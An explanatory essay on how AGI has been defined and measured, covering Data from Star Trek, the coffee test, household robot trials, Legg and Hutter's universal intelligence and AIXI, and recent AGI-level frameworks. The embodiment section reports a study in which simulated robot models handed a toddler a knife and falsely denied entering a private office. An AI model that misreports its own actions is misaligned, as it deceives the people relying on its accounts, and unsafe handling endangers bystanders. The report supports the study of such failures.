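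Maddox then says that sentience requires intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Entropia's forum post *data and the nature of sentience* reproduces the exchange. Maddox immediately grants that Data is intelligent, because he has "the ability to learn and understand, and to cope with new situations". This is close to a definition of AGI, and both sides accept that Data meets it.

To show that Data is self-aware, Picard asks him what he is doing. Data answers that he is taking part in a hearing about whether he is a person or property, and that his life may depend on it. His answer shows that he can represent his own position and what is at stake in it, which is again something he can do. The hearing cannot settle whether Data is conscious, because nobody can say how to measure consciousness. The judge leaves the question open and rules that Data may choose for himself. Tom's Guide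 points out that Picard never proves that Data is sentient.

Both sides in the hearing therefore accept that Data has general intelligence, but they disagree about his moral status. Maddox wants thousands of Datas to replace people in dangerous work. He values them because they could do almost anything, but denies that they would have any right to refuse. Gubrud had a similar use in mind for advanced AGI.

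Moral status can also exist without general intelligence. The philosopher Peter Singer bases it on the capacity to suffer, so a mouse may have a claim on people although it can't do very much. The Conversation suggests that Data might suffer even if he feels no pain, for example if a damaged limb prevented him from saving a crewmate. This seems doubtful, because a chess program that loses a game also fails to reach its goal, and few people would say it suffers. Anyone who infers Data's rights from his abilities needs a further premise about what gives a being rights. Proof that he isn't conscious would weaken his claim to rights, and might defeat it, but it wouldn't make his intelligence any less general.

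### Fictional evidence

It may seem unwise to base any of this on a television character. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, warns in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) against starting discussions of advanced AI from films and novels. He points out that a forecast spreads probability over many outcomes, whereas a storyteller has to choose one and fill in the details. To illustrate, he parodies a story written as a forecast, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%.

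He also argues that the hardest part of an open question is finding the possibilities that deserve attention. He treats the plot of *The Matrix* as a "100-bit proposition", one possibility among 2<sup>100</sup>. Someone would need about 98 bits of evidence to narrow these down to four, and only then would it make sense to ask whether the plot will come true. A person who starts with the film skips nearly all of this narrowing. Yudkowsky says viewers reason as though the film were a historical case from another planet, even though they don't believe the events happened.

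Tom's Guide makes the mistake of treating a scriptwriter's choice as evidence about what machines can do. In "The Ensigns of Command", Data explains that his violin playing combines the techniques of two masters. The article concludes that if Data's abilities are a reasonable guess about the future, AI may never be able to synthesise new ideas.

But fiction can supply a concept without supplying evidence. Someone who says "by AGI I mean something like Data" isn't predicting that anyone will build him. They are using him as philosophers use thought experiments, and whether he would count as an AGI doesn't depend on whether he could exist. This is enough to justify using Data to clarify a definition.

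Part of the warning still applies, because a story also determines which features appear together. Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*, told the actor who played Data that the character would become more and more human but never quite get there. Data therefore had to lack some human traits at the start, and the writers chose emotional ones. Anyone who takes Data as a template may expect a general machine to be bad at small talk but physically very capable. AI has developed in almost the opposite order, since language models could write a tactful condolence letter long before robots could fold towels in an unfamiliar house.

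### The coffee test

The best-known test of a general machine's physical abilities is whether it can make a cup of coffee. It comes from a 2007 interview in which Steve Wozniak predicted that robots would each master a single job and that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". He thought a person takes 10 or 20 years to learn everything involved. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) replied that he had confused learning with problem-solving. A visitor can find the kitchen in an unfamiliar house in seconds, and most of those years are spent learning basic skills such as walking, which engineers could in principle program directly.

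Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* turns the remark into a test, which its author proposed at a workshop that Goertzel and Itamar Arel organised at the University of Tennessee. It has these steps:

1. The robot starts at the door of a typical house or apartment and has to ring or knock.
2. It explains itself to the householder and enters when invited. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robots.
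3. It finds the kitchen.
4. It locates the coffee and the equipment.
5. It makes the coffee to the householder's taste.
6. It serves the coffee in another room.

The robot may ask questions, and will need to ask how the householder likes the coffee, but nobody may help it physically.

The author thinks this tests general intelligence mainly because nobody sets up the task beforehand, so the robot must find the problems as well as solve them. Programmers could give it a database of every coffee machine on the market, but they couldn't write out the hand movements for every combination of machine, container and worktop. There would also be little point in programming all the skills by hand, since it would be cheaper to build a coffee machine into the robot. The only economical approach, on this view, is to build a robot that can learn any similar chore. The author guesses that a 10-year-old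 who practised for a week in various homes could make coffee in the vast majority of others.

The economic argument is weaker now that developers train robots on examples instead of programming each movement. A company that wanted to pass the test could collect recordings from thousands of kitchens, and a robot trained on them might still be unable to change a bed. Passing therefore wouldn't prove that a robot was an AGI. The author presents the test as a first hurdle for an AGI with a body.

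### Whether an AGI needs a body

One argument for requiring physical ability is that people do so many physical things. If the standard is "anything humans can do", it is odd to leave out cooking, nursing and repairing a roof.

A more interesting argument is that physical situations test understanding. The Queensland Brain Institute maintains that robots such as Boston Dynamics' Atlas are already agile enough for housework but have difficulty making sense of their surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) reports a similar finding from tests of five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when the situations were described in writing, but they often failed to understand what was around them when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100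 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so these figures don't predict how often a robot would go wrong in a real home. But poor physical dexterity can't explain why a model tells someone that it never went into an office. The models seem to have shown worse judgment when they had to work out the situation for themselves than when they read a description of it.

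The usual argument against requiring a body is that a paralysed person can't make coffee but is still generally intelligent. This rules out any definition of AGI that requires passing the coffee test.

The example of paralysed people proves less than is sometimes supposed, however, because they have lost the means of acting but kept their understanding of the physical world. They can still tell a helper which cupboard to try, or see that a jug is about to overflow. A machine that couldn't guide a helper through an unfamiliar kitchen would lack something they have. A fairer test would be to lend the machine a body, or a helper who does exactly what it says without adding any common sense, and see how well it copes. Definitions that count only cognitive tasks could include such a test, because it doesn't measure motor skill.

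### What robots can do in unfamiliar homes

Forecasts of household robots have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. By late 2026, robots could do a fair number of chores, but how well they did them depended heavily on how familiar and how long the chore was.

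The highest success rates come from short, fixed tasks. *RxBrain*, a July 2026 paper on a model for controlling robots, reports success rates of 97% for setting a table, 95% for folding and storing glasses, and 68% for picking up trash. After training on recordings from real robots, the model controlled a real robot in 100 trials of each task.

Longer chores that involve moving around are harder. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) tested the model LingBot-VLA-2.0 under conditions like those in its training. It finished sorting a refrigerator in 60% of attempts and cleaning a stove in 66.7%. Its scores for partial progress were higher, at 77.1 and 84.3 out of 100, because a robot can complete most of a chore and then fail at one step.

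Evidence from homes is often less precise, because a demonstration or a service on sale doesn't show how often the robots fail. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a robot that fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes in a model apartment. Its maker had also sent a first batch of 100 robots for testing in households. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports that a San Francisco company already offers home cleaning by humanoid robots.

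*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the experiment of lending a machine a body. It connects OpenAI's GPT Astra, a general-purpose model not built for robots, to a humanoid called the Unitree G1. The model receives images from the robot, keeps some of them as a memory of the room, and chooses from a library of ready-made skills such as walking somewhere, picking up an object or opening a drawer. After each action it receives feedback on whether the action worked, and it can change its plan. In a kitchen new to the system, the robot gathered up coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched some medicine that was out of view when the user asked for it. The paper presents these as demonstrations, so they show that a model without a body can direct one, but not how reliably it does so.

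The best measurement of performance in strangers' homes comes from the American company Figure. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its humanoid to work there "without any new training". *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the robot ran a model called Helix 2.5, had no recordings from any of the homes, and had to deal with unfamiliar objects and layouts. The chores included folding towels, making beds and picking things up, and no test task made up more than 1.9% of the model's general pretraining material. Under blind evaluation, 爱范儿 reports, the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, compared with 9% for the same hardware with the same task training but without the general pretraining.

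The jump from 9% to 56% is good evidence that broad training helps a robot in places it has never been. But 56% is still far below the reliability needed for the coffee test, which has six steps in a row. If a robot had a 56% chance of completing each step, and the chances were independent, it would complete the whole test with probability 0.56<sup>6</sup>, or about 3%. To succeed in nine homes out of ten, it would need to get each step right about 98% of the time. This comparison is rough, because the steps of the coffee test may be easier or harder than Figure's chores, but the robot would still be much less reliable than the 10-year-old in Foresight Institute's example.

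## Universal intelligence: success averaged over all computable environments

The any-context criterion also has a mathematical version. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and concluded that their common core is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically. The "wide range" includes every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, not only Newell and Simon's "real" situations.

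### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that receives those actions and returns observations and rewards. The agent and the environment take turns. Observations are whatever the agent can perceive, and rewards are numbers that indicate how well it is doing.

In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The possible actions are 0, 1 and 2, the observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. A more capable agent would keep track of the results and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

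Formally, an agent *π* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment *μ* is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The agent's internal workings don't matter, so *π* could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

The agent's success in one environment is the total reward it can expect:

*V*(*π*, *μ*) = **E**(*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + *r*<sub>3</sub> + …)

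Here *r*<sub>1</sub> is the first reward, *r*<sub>2</sub> the second and so on, and **E** is the average over all chance outcomes. The sum never ends, so it could be infinite for good and bad agents alike. Researchers usually prevent this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate. But if each step into the future reduces a reward's value by 5%, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need longer plans. Legg and Hutter instead allowed only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so *V* always lies between 0 and 1.

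### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight in an average. Legg and Hutter weighted each one by its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The same measure applies to strings. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K* because a very short program can print zeros in a loop, while a string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has a high *K* because no program much shorter than the string will print it.

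Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, which is therefore 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. The universal intelligence of an agent is the weighted sum of its success in all of them:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Legg and Hutter justified these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 to come next. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so they reward people for using Occam's razor. Giving simple environments more weight also rewards agents that prefer simple hypotheses, because they do better on average.

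Universal intelligence measures success on average, so one failure shouldn't count heavily against an agent that generally chooses well. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to $10 notes one at a time and asks "Yes or no?". Anyone who says "yes" gets the note in the first twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A dim player who had never noticed the pattern might say "no" in that round and survive, but "yes" was still the intelligent choice.

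*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Weights over infinitely many environments must eventually shrink for their sum to stay finite, but they don't have to halve with each added bit of complexity. They could be equal up to some level of complexity and fall very slowly after that. The steep preference for simple environments is therefore a choice, and it strongly affects which agents score well.

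### AIXI and lesser agents

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. It starts by assuming that it could be in any computable environment, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it lowers the probability of environments in which that observation was unlikely. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward across all the environments that remain possible.

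Legg and Hutter also ranked some much simpler agents. An agent that acts at random scores very low. One that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, and one that also remembers the previous step scores higher still. Deep Blue ranks below the agent with the table, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns in anything else.

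Legg and Hutter were less sure how well people would score. A person should do well in very simple environments, but the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, so some learning algorithms might outscore people in more complex environments. Legg and Hutter also set no threshold for AGI. Their measure can rank two machines but can't show that either is an AGI unless someone adds a threshold, and human performance may be an awkward choice.

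### A specialist and a generalist

To see how the weighting works, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits. A specialist gets the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets half the reward in each.

| Environment | *K* | Weight 2<sup>−*K*</sup> | Specialist's *V* | Generalist's *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
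| B | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 | about 0.001 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.25** | **about 0.157** |

The specialist wins, even though it is useless in two environments out of three. Universal intelligence is a weighted total, so an agent can make up for any number of failures by succeeding in the environments that carry most of the weight. The any-context criterion doesn't allow this, because it requires a machine to act well in every situation. Deep Blue scores badly partly because it is narrow, but also because its one environment takes a fairly long program to describe. An equally narrow expert in something very simple could score much higher.

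The full measure includes infinitely many environments, but a few simple ones still carry most of the weight. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of it. They point out that a genius who was not very good at simple things would get a bad score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) likewise objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

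Now suppose that environments A and C swap complexities, so that A has 10 bits and C has 2. Neither agent has changed, but the specialist's score drops from 0.25 to about 0.001, while the generalist still scores 0.157 and now wins easily.

### Dependence on the reference machine

This exchange can happen because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one line in a language designed for lists may take a page in another. Defining *K* requires choosing a "reference machine", in effect a programming language, and there is no standard choice.

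For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. One universal machine can imitate another using a translator program of fixed length, so changing machines changes *K* by at most the length of the translator. For a string of a billion bits, a difference of a few hundred bits is negligible. But universal intelligence uses *K* as an exponent, so a difference of *c* bits can multiply or divide a weight by 2<sup>*c*</sup>. In the example, A's complexity rose by only 8 bits, which divided its weight by 256.

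Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could alter agents' relative scores, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this is not guaranteed in general, even for AIXI.

One of their proofs starts with AIXI's first move, say "left". There is a computable environment in which "left" leads to zero reward for ever and any other first move leads to the maximum reward for ever. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, so AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

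The generalist in the three-environment example seemed to avoid this problem only because it earned exactly the same reward in every environment. The proof shows that no real agent with a definite first move can do this, since for any first move there is an environment that penalizes it.

Another of their constructions changes what AIXI believes instead of how a tester scores it. A suitable machine can make AIXI nearly certain that departing from some fixed routine would lead to zero reward forever. As long as AIXI expects some reward from the routine, it never departs from it and so never learns that this belief is false. If the routine correctly predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence, AIXI will be right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, although it may still serve as a gold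 standard for AI.

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural choices, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate an ordinary machine with a short translator. That wouldn't exclude much, because a machine that makes AIXI follow a routine until its expected reward falls below one thousandth needs a translator of only about 10 bits. Requiring a short translator in the other direction is stricter, but someone still has to decide which machine counts as ordinary.

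AIXI itself is easier to repair than the measure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can reduce the damage from a bad starting point. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts as if it were true. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that eventually does well on any machine, in a weak sense, but it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, which is inappropriate where some mistakes can't be undone.

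The most serious objection to universal intelligence as a definition of AGI is that it depends on the choice of reference machine. The formula includes all situations, but that choice determines how much weight each one gets.

### Computability and computing cost

No program can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because the measure depends on *K*. Finding the *K* of something would require running every shorter program to see whether it produces the same thing. Some of these programs never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason.

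Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. In practice, mathematicians use statistical tests and accept that a sequence might pass them all and still have a hidden pattern. If they defined randomness by the tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed. This is a good reply, and it also counts against defining AGI by a list of benchmarks, since someone could build a system that passed them all without being generally intelligent.

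Goldfeder and colleagues make a related objection, calling the definition "not feasible" because nothing with finite resources could have strong ability in so many environments. But universal intelligence is a matter of degree, so an agent can have some of it without excelling everywhere. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable. But it argues from existing approximations of AIXI that, given the right algorithms, the score should in principle rise continuously with more computing power and data.

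Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, at least in their version of the measure, which discounts later rewards. Such an agent follows a stored table of the moves AIXI would make until the remaining rewards are too small to matter, perhaps for the first thousand steps, and can then choose its moves in any way.

The table would be far too large for anyone to build, but the measure ignores its size. Legg and Hutter argue that if the laws of physics limit every machine's resources, a definition doesn't need to mention the limits. They also argue that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent because they used so much computing power. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the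 person just because it had a smaller brain.

Other researchers build resource limits into the definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses Legg and Hutter's proposal alongside one by Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Hernández-Orallo and Dowe warn that ignoring computing time makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, because searching through every possibility would count as a good method.

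The rat example is persuasive about size but less so about speed. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so an agent can think for a million years before each action without lowering its score. Real situations usually change while the agent is thinking. A robot that takes an hour to work out how to catch a falling cup has not acted appropriately, however good its plan is. The framework could account for speed by letting the environment continue while the agent does nothing, but then someone has to decide whether a step lasts a nanosecond or a year.

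### Goals as rewards

Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't assume that every agent understands language. People train a dog by rewarding it for the right behavior, and the same method works for any machine that seeks rewards. But they acknowledge that a low score may mean either that the agent couldn't do the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

A deeper difficulty is that rewards don't come from the environment itself. A person who touches a hot stove feels pain because of how the human body interprets the event. Putting the reward inside the agent might reflect this better, but an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, but they leave it out for simplicity.

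In Newell and Simon's definition, behavior has to suit the system's own ends. Universal intelligence also reverses this part of the definition by using rewards, so the ends come from the environment. A brilliant machine that cared only about proving theorems and ignored its rewards would get a low score. Measuring intelligence by these rewards fits Gubrud's idea of AGI better than Pennachin and Goertzel's.

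*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalizes AIXI so that it needs no reward signal. Environments return only observations, and a utility function assigns a value to each complete history of actions and observations. The goal could then be, for example, to keep a forest alive, provided that the history contains enough information to tell whether the forest is alive. The utility function must be continuous to guarantee that a best policy exists. Roughly, this means that events in the very distant future can affect a history's value only slightly. Using a utility function allows many more goals, but it doesn't remove the dependence on a reference machine.

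### From the definition to a test

The oldest practical test related to universal intelligence is the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and a colleague developed in the late 1990s. Test-takers give the next letter in a series, as in many IQ tests, but the C-test grades each series by a computable form of complexity, the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time. The series *a, d, g, j* has a complexity of 9, and the answer is *m*. The series *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* has a complexity of 12. It alternates between a series that runs backwards from *a* and one that moves forwards two letters at a time, so the answer is *g*.

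People's C-test scores correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But other researchers later showed that fairly simple specialised programs could do reasonably well on IQ tests, so a good score on this kind of question doesn't establish general intelligence. Legg and Hutter also objected that the test-taker only watches a pattern and never has to act. Work on the approach continues, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) presents a new C-test that uses large language models as a reference.

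Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed an interactive test, the "anytime" test, so called because the tester can stop it whenever they like and still get an estimate. They changed several features of universal intelligence:

- The complexity of an environment includes the logarithm of its longest response time, so slow environments count as complex.
- The agent's actions must always be able to affect its future rewards. This excludes environments that pay the same whatever the agent does.
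- Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average 0.
- The score is an average over a finite sample of environments, and none of them appears twice.

The test begins with the simplest environments and allows the agent a microsecond in each. After every environment the time allowance grows by half. The complexity level *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) changes according to the average reward *R*:

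*ξ*<sub>new</sub> = *ξ* + *ξR*/2

An agent that averages 0.5 at level 8 moves up to level 10, and one that averages −0.5 moves down to level 6. An agent therefore can't return to easy environments without first lowering its score. A person who needs a second to press a button would do nothing in the first few dozen environments, but the time allowed for each environment exceeds a second by the 36th, when the whole test has lasted only about three seconds.

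The design handles computability and speed better than relevance. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe admit that a randomly generated environment is extremely unlikely to contain other intelligent beings, whereas people and animals evolved among them. They suggest adding other agents to the environments. Without them, an agent could do well on the test and still be unable to bargain, teach or detect lies.

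Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the original formula. They took a programming language with eight symbols, added an instruction for random events, and generated environments by writing random programs in it. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate *K*. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. An agent's score, its "Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient", is its average reward over the sample. As in the anytime test, random behavior scores zero.

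Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as they had expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by an agent that only tracked the average reward for each action, three increasingly sophisticated versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and finally MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs every agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn. When they gave MC-AIXI more computing effort for planning, its score rose consistently.

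The ranking stayed broadly the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols in the agents' inputs and outputs, or the order in which observations and rewards arrived. This is some evidence that the perverse machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs are not typical. But all these variants belonged to one small language, and Legg and Veness call their result a single data point. The agents were also quite similar, since all were designed to learn from rewards.

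Comparisons with people are less encouraging. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than simple Q-learning in a related test by another team, which used small environments of three to nine states. They suspect the environments had a random structure that suits algorithms better than people. If so, the test undervalued human intelligence, which most definitions of AGI take as their standard. A defender of universal intelligence could answer that people are less general than they think.

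Legg and Veness suggest making the test more relevant to ordinary life by choosing a more complex reference machine that resembles the real world. A moderately complex one might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. In the most ambitious version, each challenge would come up about as often as it does in reality, so a kitchen would carry more weight than an abstract puzzle with a short program. Such a machine would be very difficult to build, and its designers would have to estimate which situations are likely and for whom, since a nurse, a farmer and a space probe encounter very different ones.

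## Matching the range of human cognitive abilities

Universal intelligence leaves open which situations should count most. A more practical approach uses humans as the standard, because they are the one example of general intelligence that almost everyone accepts. On this view, a machine is an AGI if it can match the range of human thinking. Shane Legg, who helped devise universal intelligence, also co-authored two Google DeepMind papers that try to make this approach precise.

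### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

- A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. An AGI therefore need not be conscious or think the way people do.
- It should require performance as well as generality. A language model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general enough.
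- It should cover cognitive and "metacognitive" tasks but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
- It should concern potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job still counts if the law stops anyone from using it.
- The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically.
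- It should describe stages on the way to AGI, not a single finishing line.

Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their definition of AGI, partly because robots lag behind other AI systems. They accept that a machine might need a body to learn some cognitive tasks, but the body would then be a way to reach AGI rather than part of the definition.

Their scale has five levels of performance above "No AI". They filled in the examples in 2023 and described them as approximate.

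| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
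| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet (this would be ASI) |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the minimum level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. They judged the language models of September 2023 "competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they classed the models as Emerging AGI overall.

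One advantage of the scale is that rival definitions can be placed at different levels, so people who disagree about whether a system is an AGI may still agree about its level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGIs because of their breadth, a standard that corresponds to Level 1. Legg's own description, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, is close to Level 2. Morris and colleagues put the definition in OpenAI's charter at Level 4.

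The scale is much less specific about breadth. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say how many a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities and are still generally intelligent. When Scientific American raised these gaps, Morris replied that choosing the right tasks was "an active area of research". "Most tasks" could mean 55% or 95% of them, and machines at those two levels would be very different.

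### Five degrees of generality

The scale also has only two columns for breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is, and they propose five levels, plus a zero level for a system that can't do anything:

1. The system masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer its ability even to closely related ones. They place AlphaGo, which plays only Go, at this level.
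2. It masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
3. It works across several domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity. They place ChatGPT-3.5 here.
4. It works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
5. It can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

The finer scale is an improvement because Morris and colleagues' "general" column could cover everything from its third level to its fifth. But a system's level still depends on how people divide human thinking into domains. Someone who counts law, medicine and accountancy as three domains will get a different "majority" from someone who counts them all as reading and reasoning. The scale also sets no standard for how well a system must do in a domain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, put ChatGPT-3.5 at the third level while noting that people needed to check its facts.

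### DeepMind's ten faculties

Any test of human breadth needs a list of human abilities. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, drew up such a list from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Morris and Legg are among the co-authors. Eight of the ten faculties are basic:

- **Perception:** taking in information through sight, sound or text
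- **Generation:** producing speech, text and actions
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters
- **Learning:** gaining new knowledge and skills
- **Memory:** keeping information over time
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions
- **Metacognition:** knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. "Generation" includes controlling a body or a robot, so the framework involves physical tasks somewhat more than *Levels of AGI* does.

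To test a system, evaluators would first give it many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check them. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. Finally, the evaluators would calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, which gives a profile instead of a single score.

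Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty could not do some real tasks that most people can do. A system that can't plan, for example, would probably struggle with long projects. They acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate these links between faculties and tasks.

The framework has not yet produced any results. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems and say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They don't say which profile would make a system an AGI. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no sample of people captures everything humans can do.

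### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives both a threshold for AGI and some scores. It defines an AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

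They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. Psychologists gave people large numbers of tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. They inferred that the tests in each group draw on a shared ability. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it, at least implicitly.

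The psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has listed 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six that were mostly physical or sensory, such as smell, touch and movement, and built their ten domains for machines from the rest.

Each domain is worth 10% of the total, and most divide into smaller parts with their own marks. The 10% for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of:

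- 2% for deduction
- 4% for induction, which means finding the rule behind some examples
- 2% for theory of mind, such as realising that a shopper doesn't know the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy
- 1% for planning, such as fitting three cities and a meeting into a 14-day trip
- 1% for adaptation, such as working out an unstated rule for sorting cards from being told "right" or "wrong"

GPT-5 got full marks for everything except induction, where it got half, and adaptation, where it got none. Its score for the domain was therefore 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7%.

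| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

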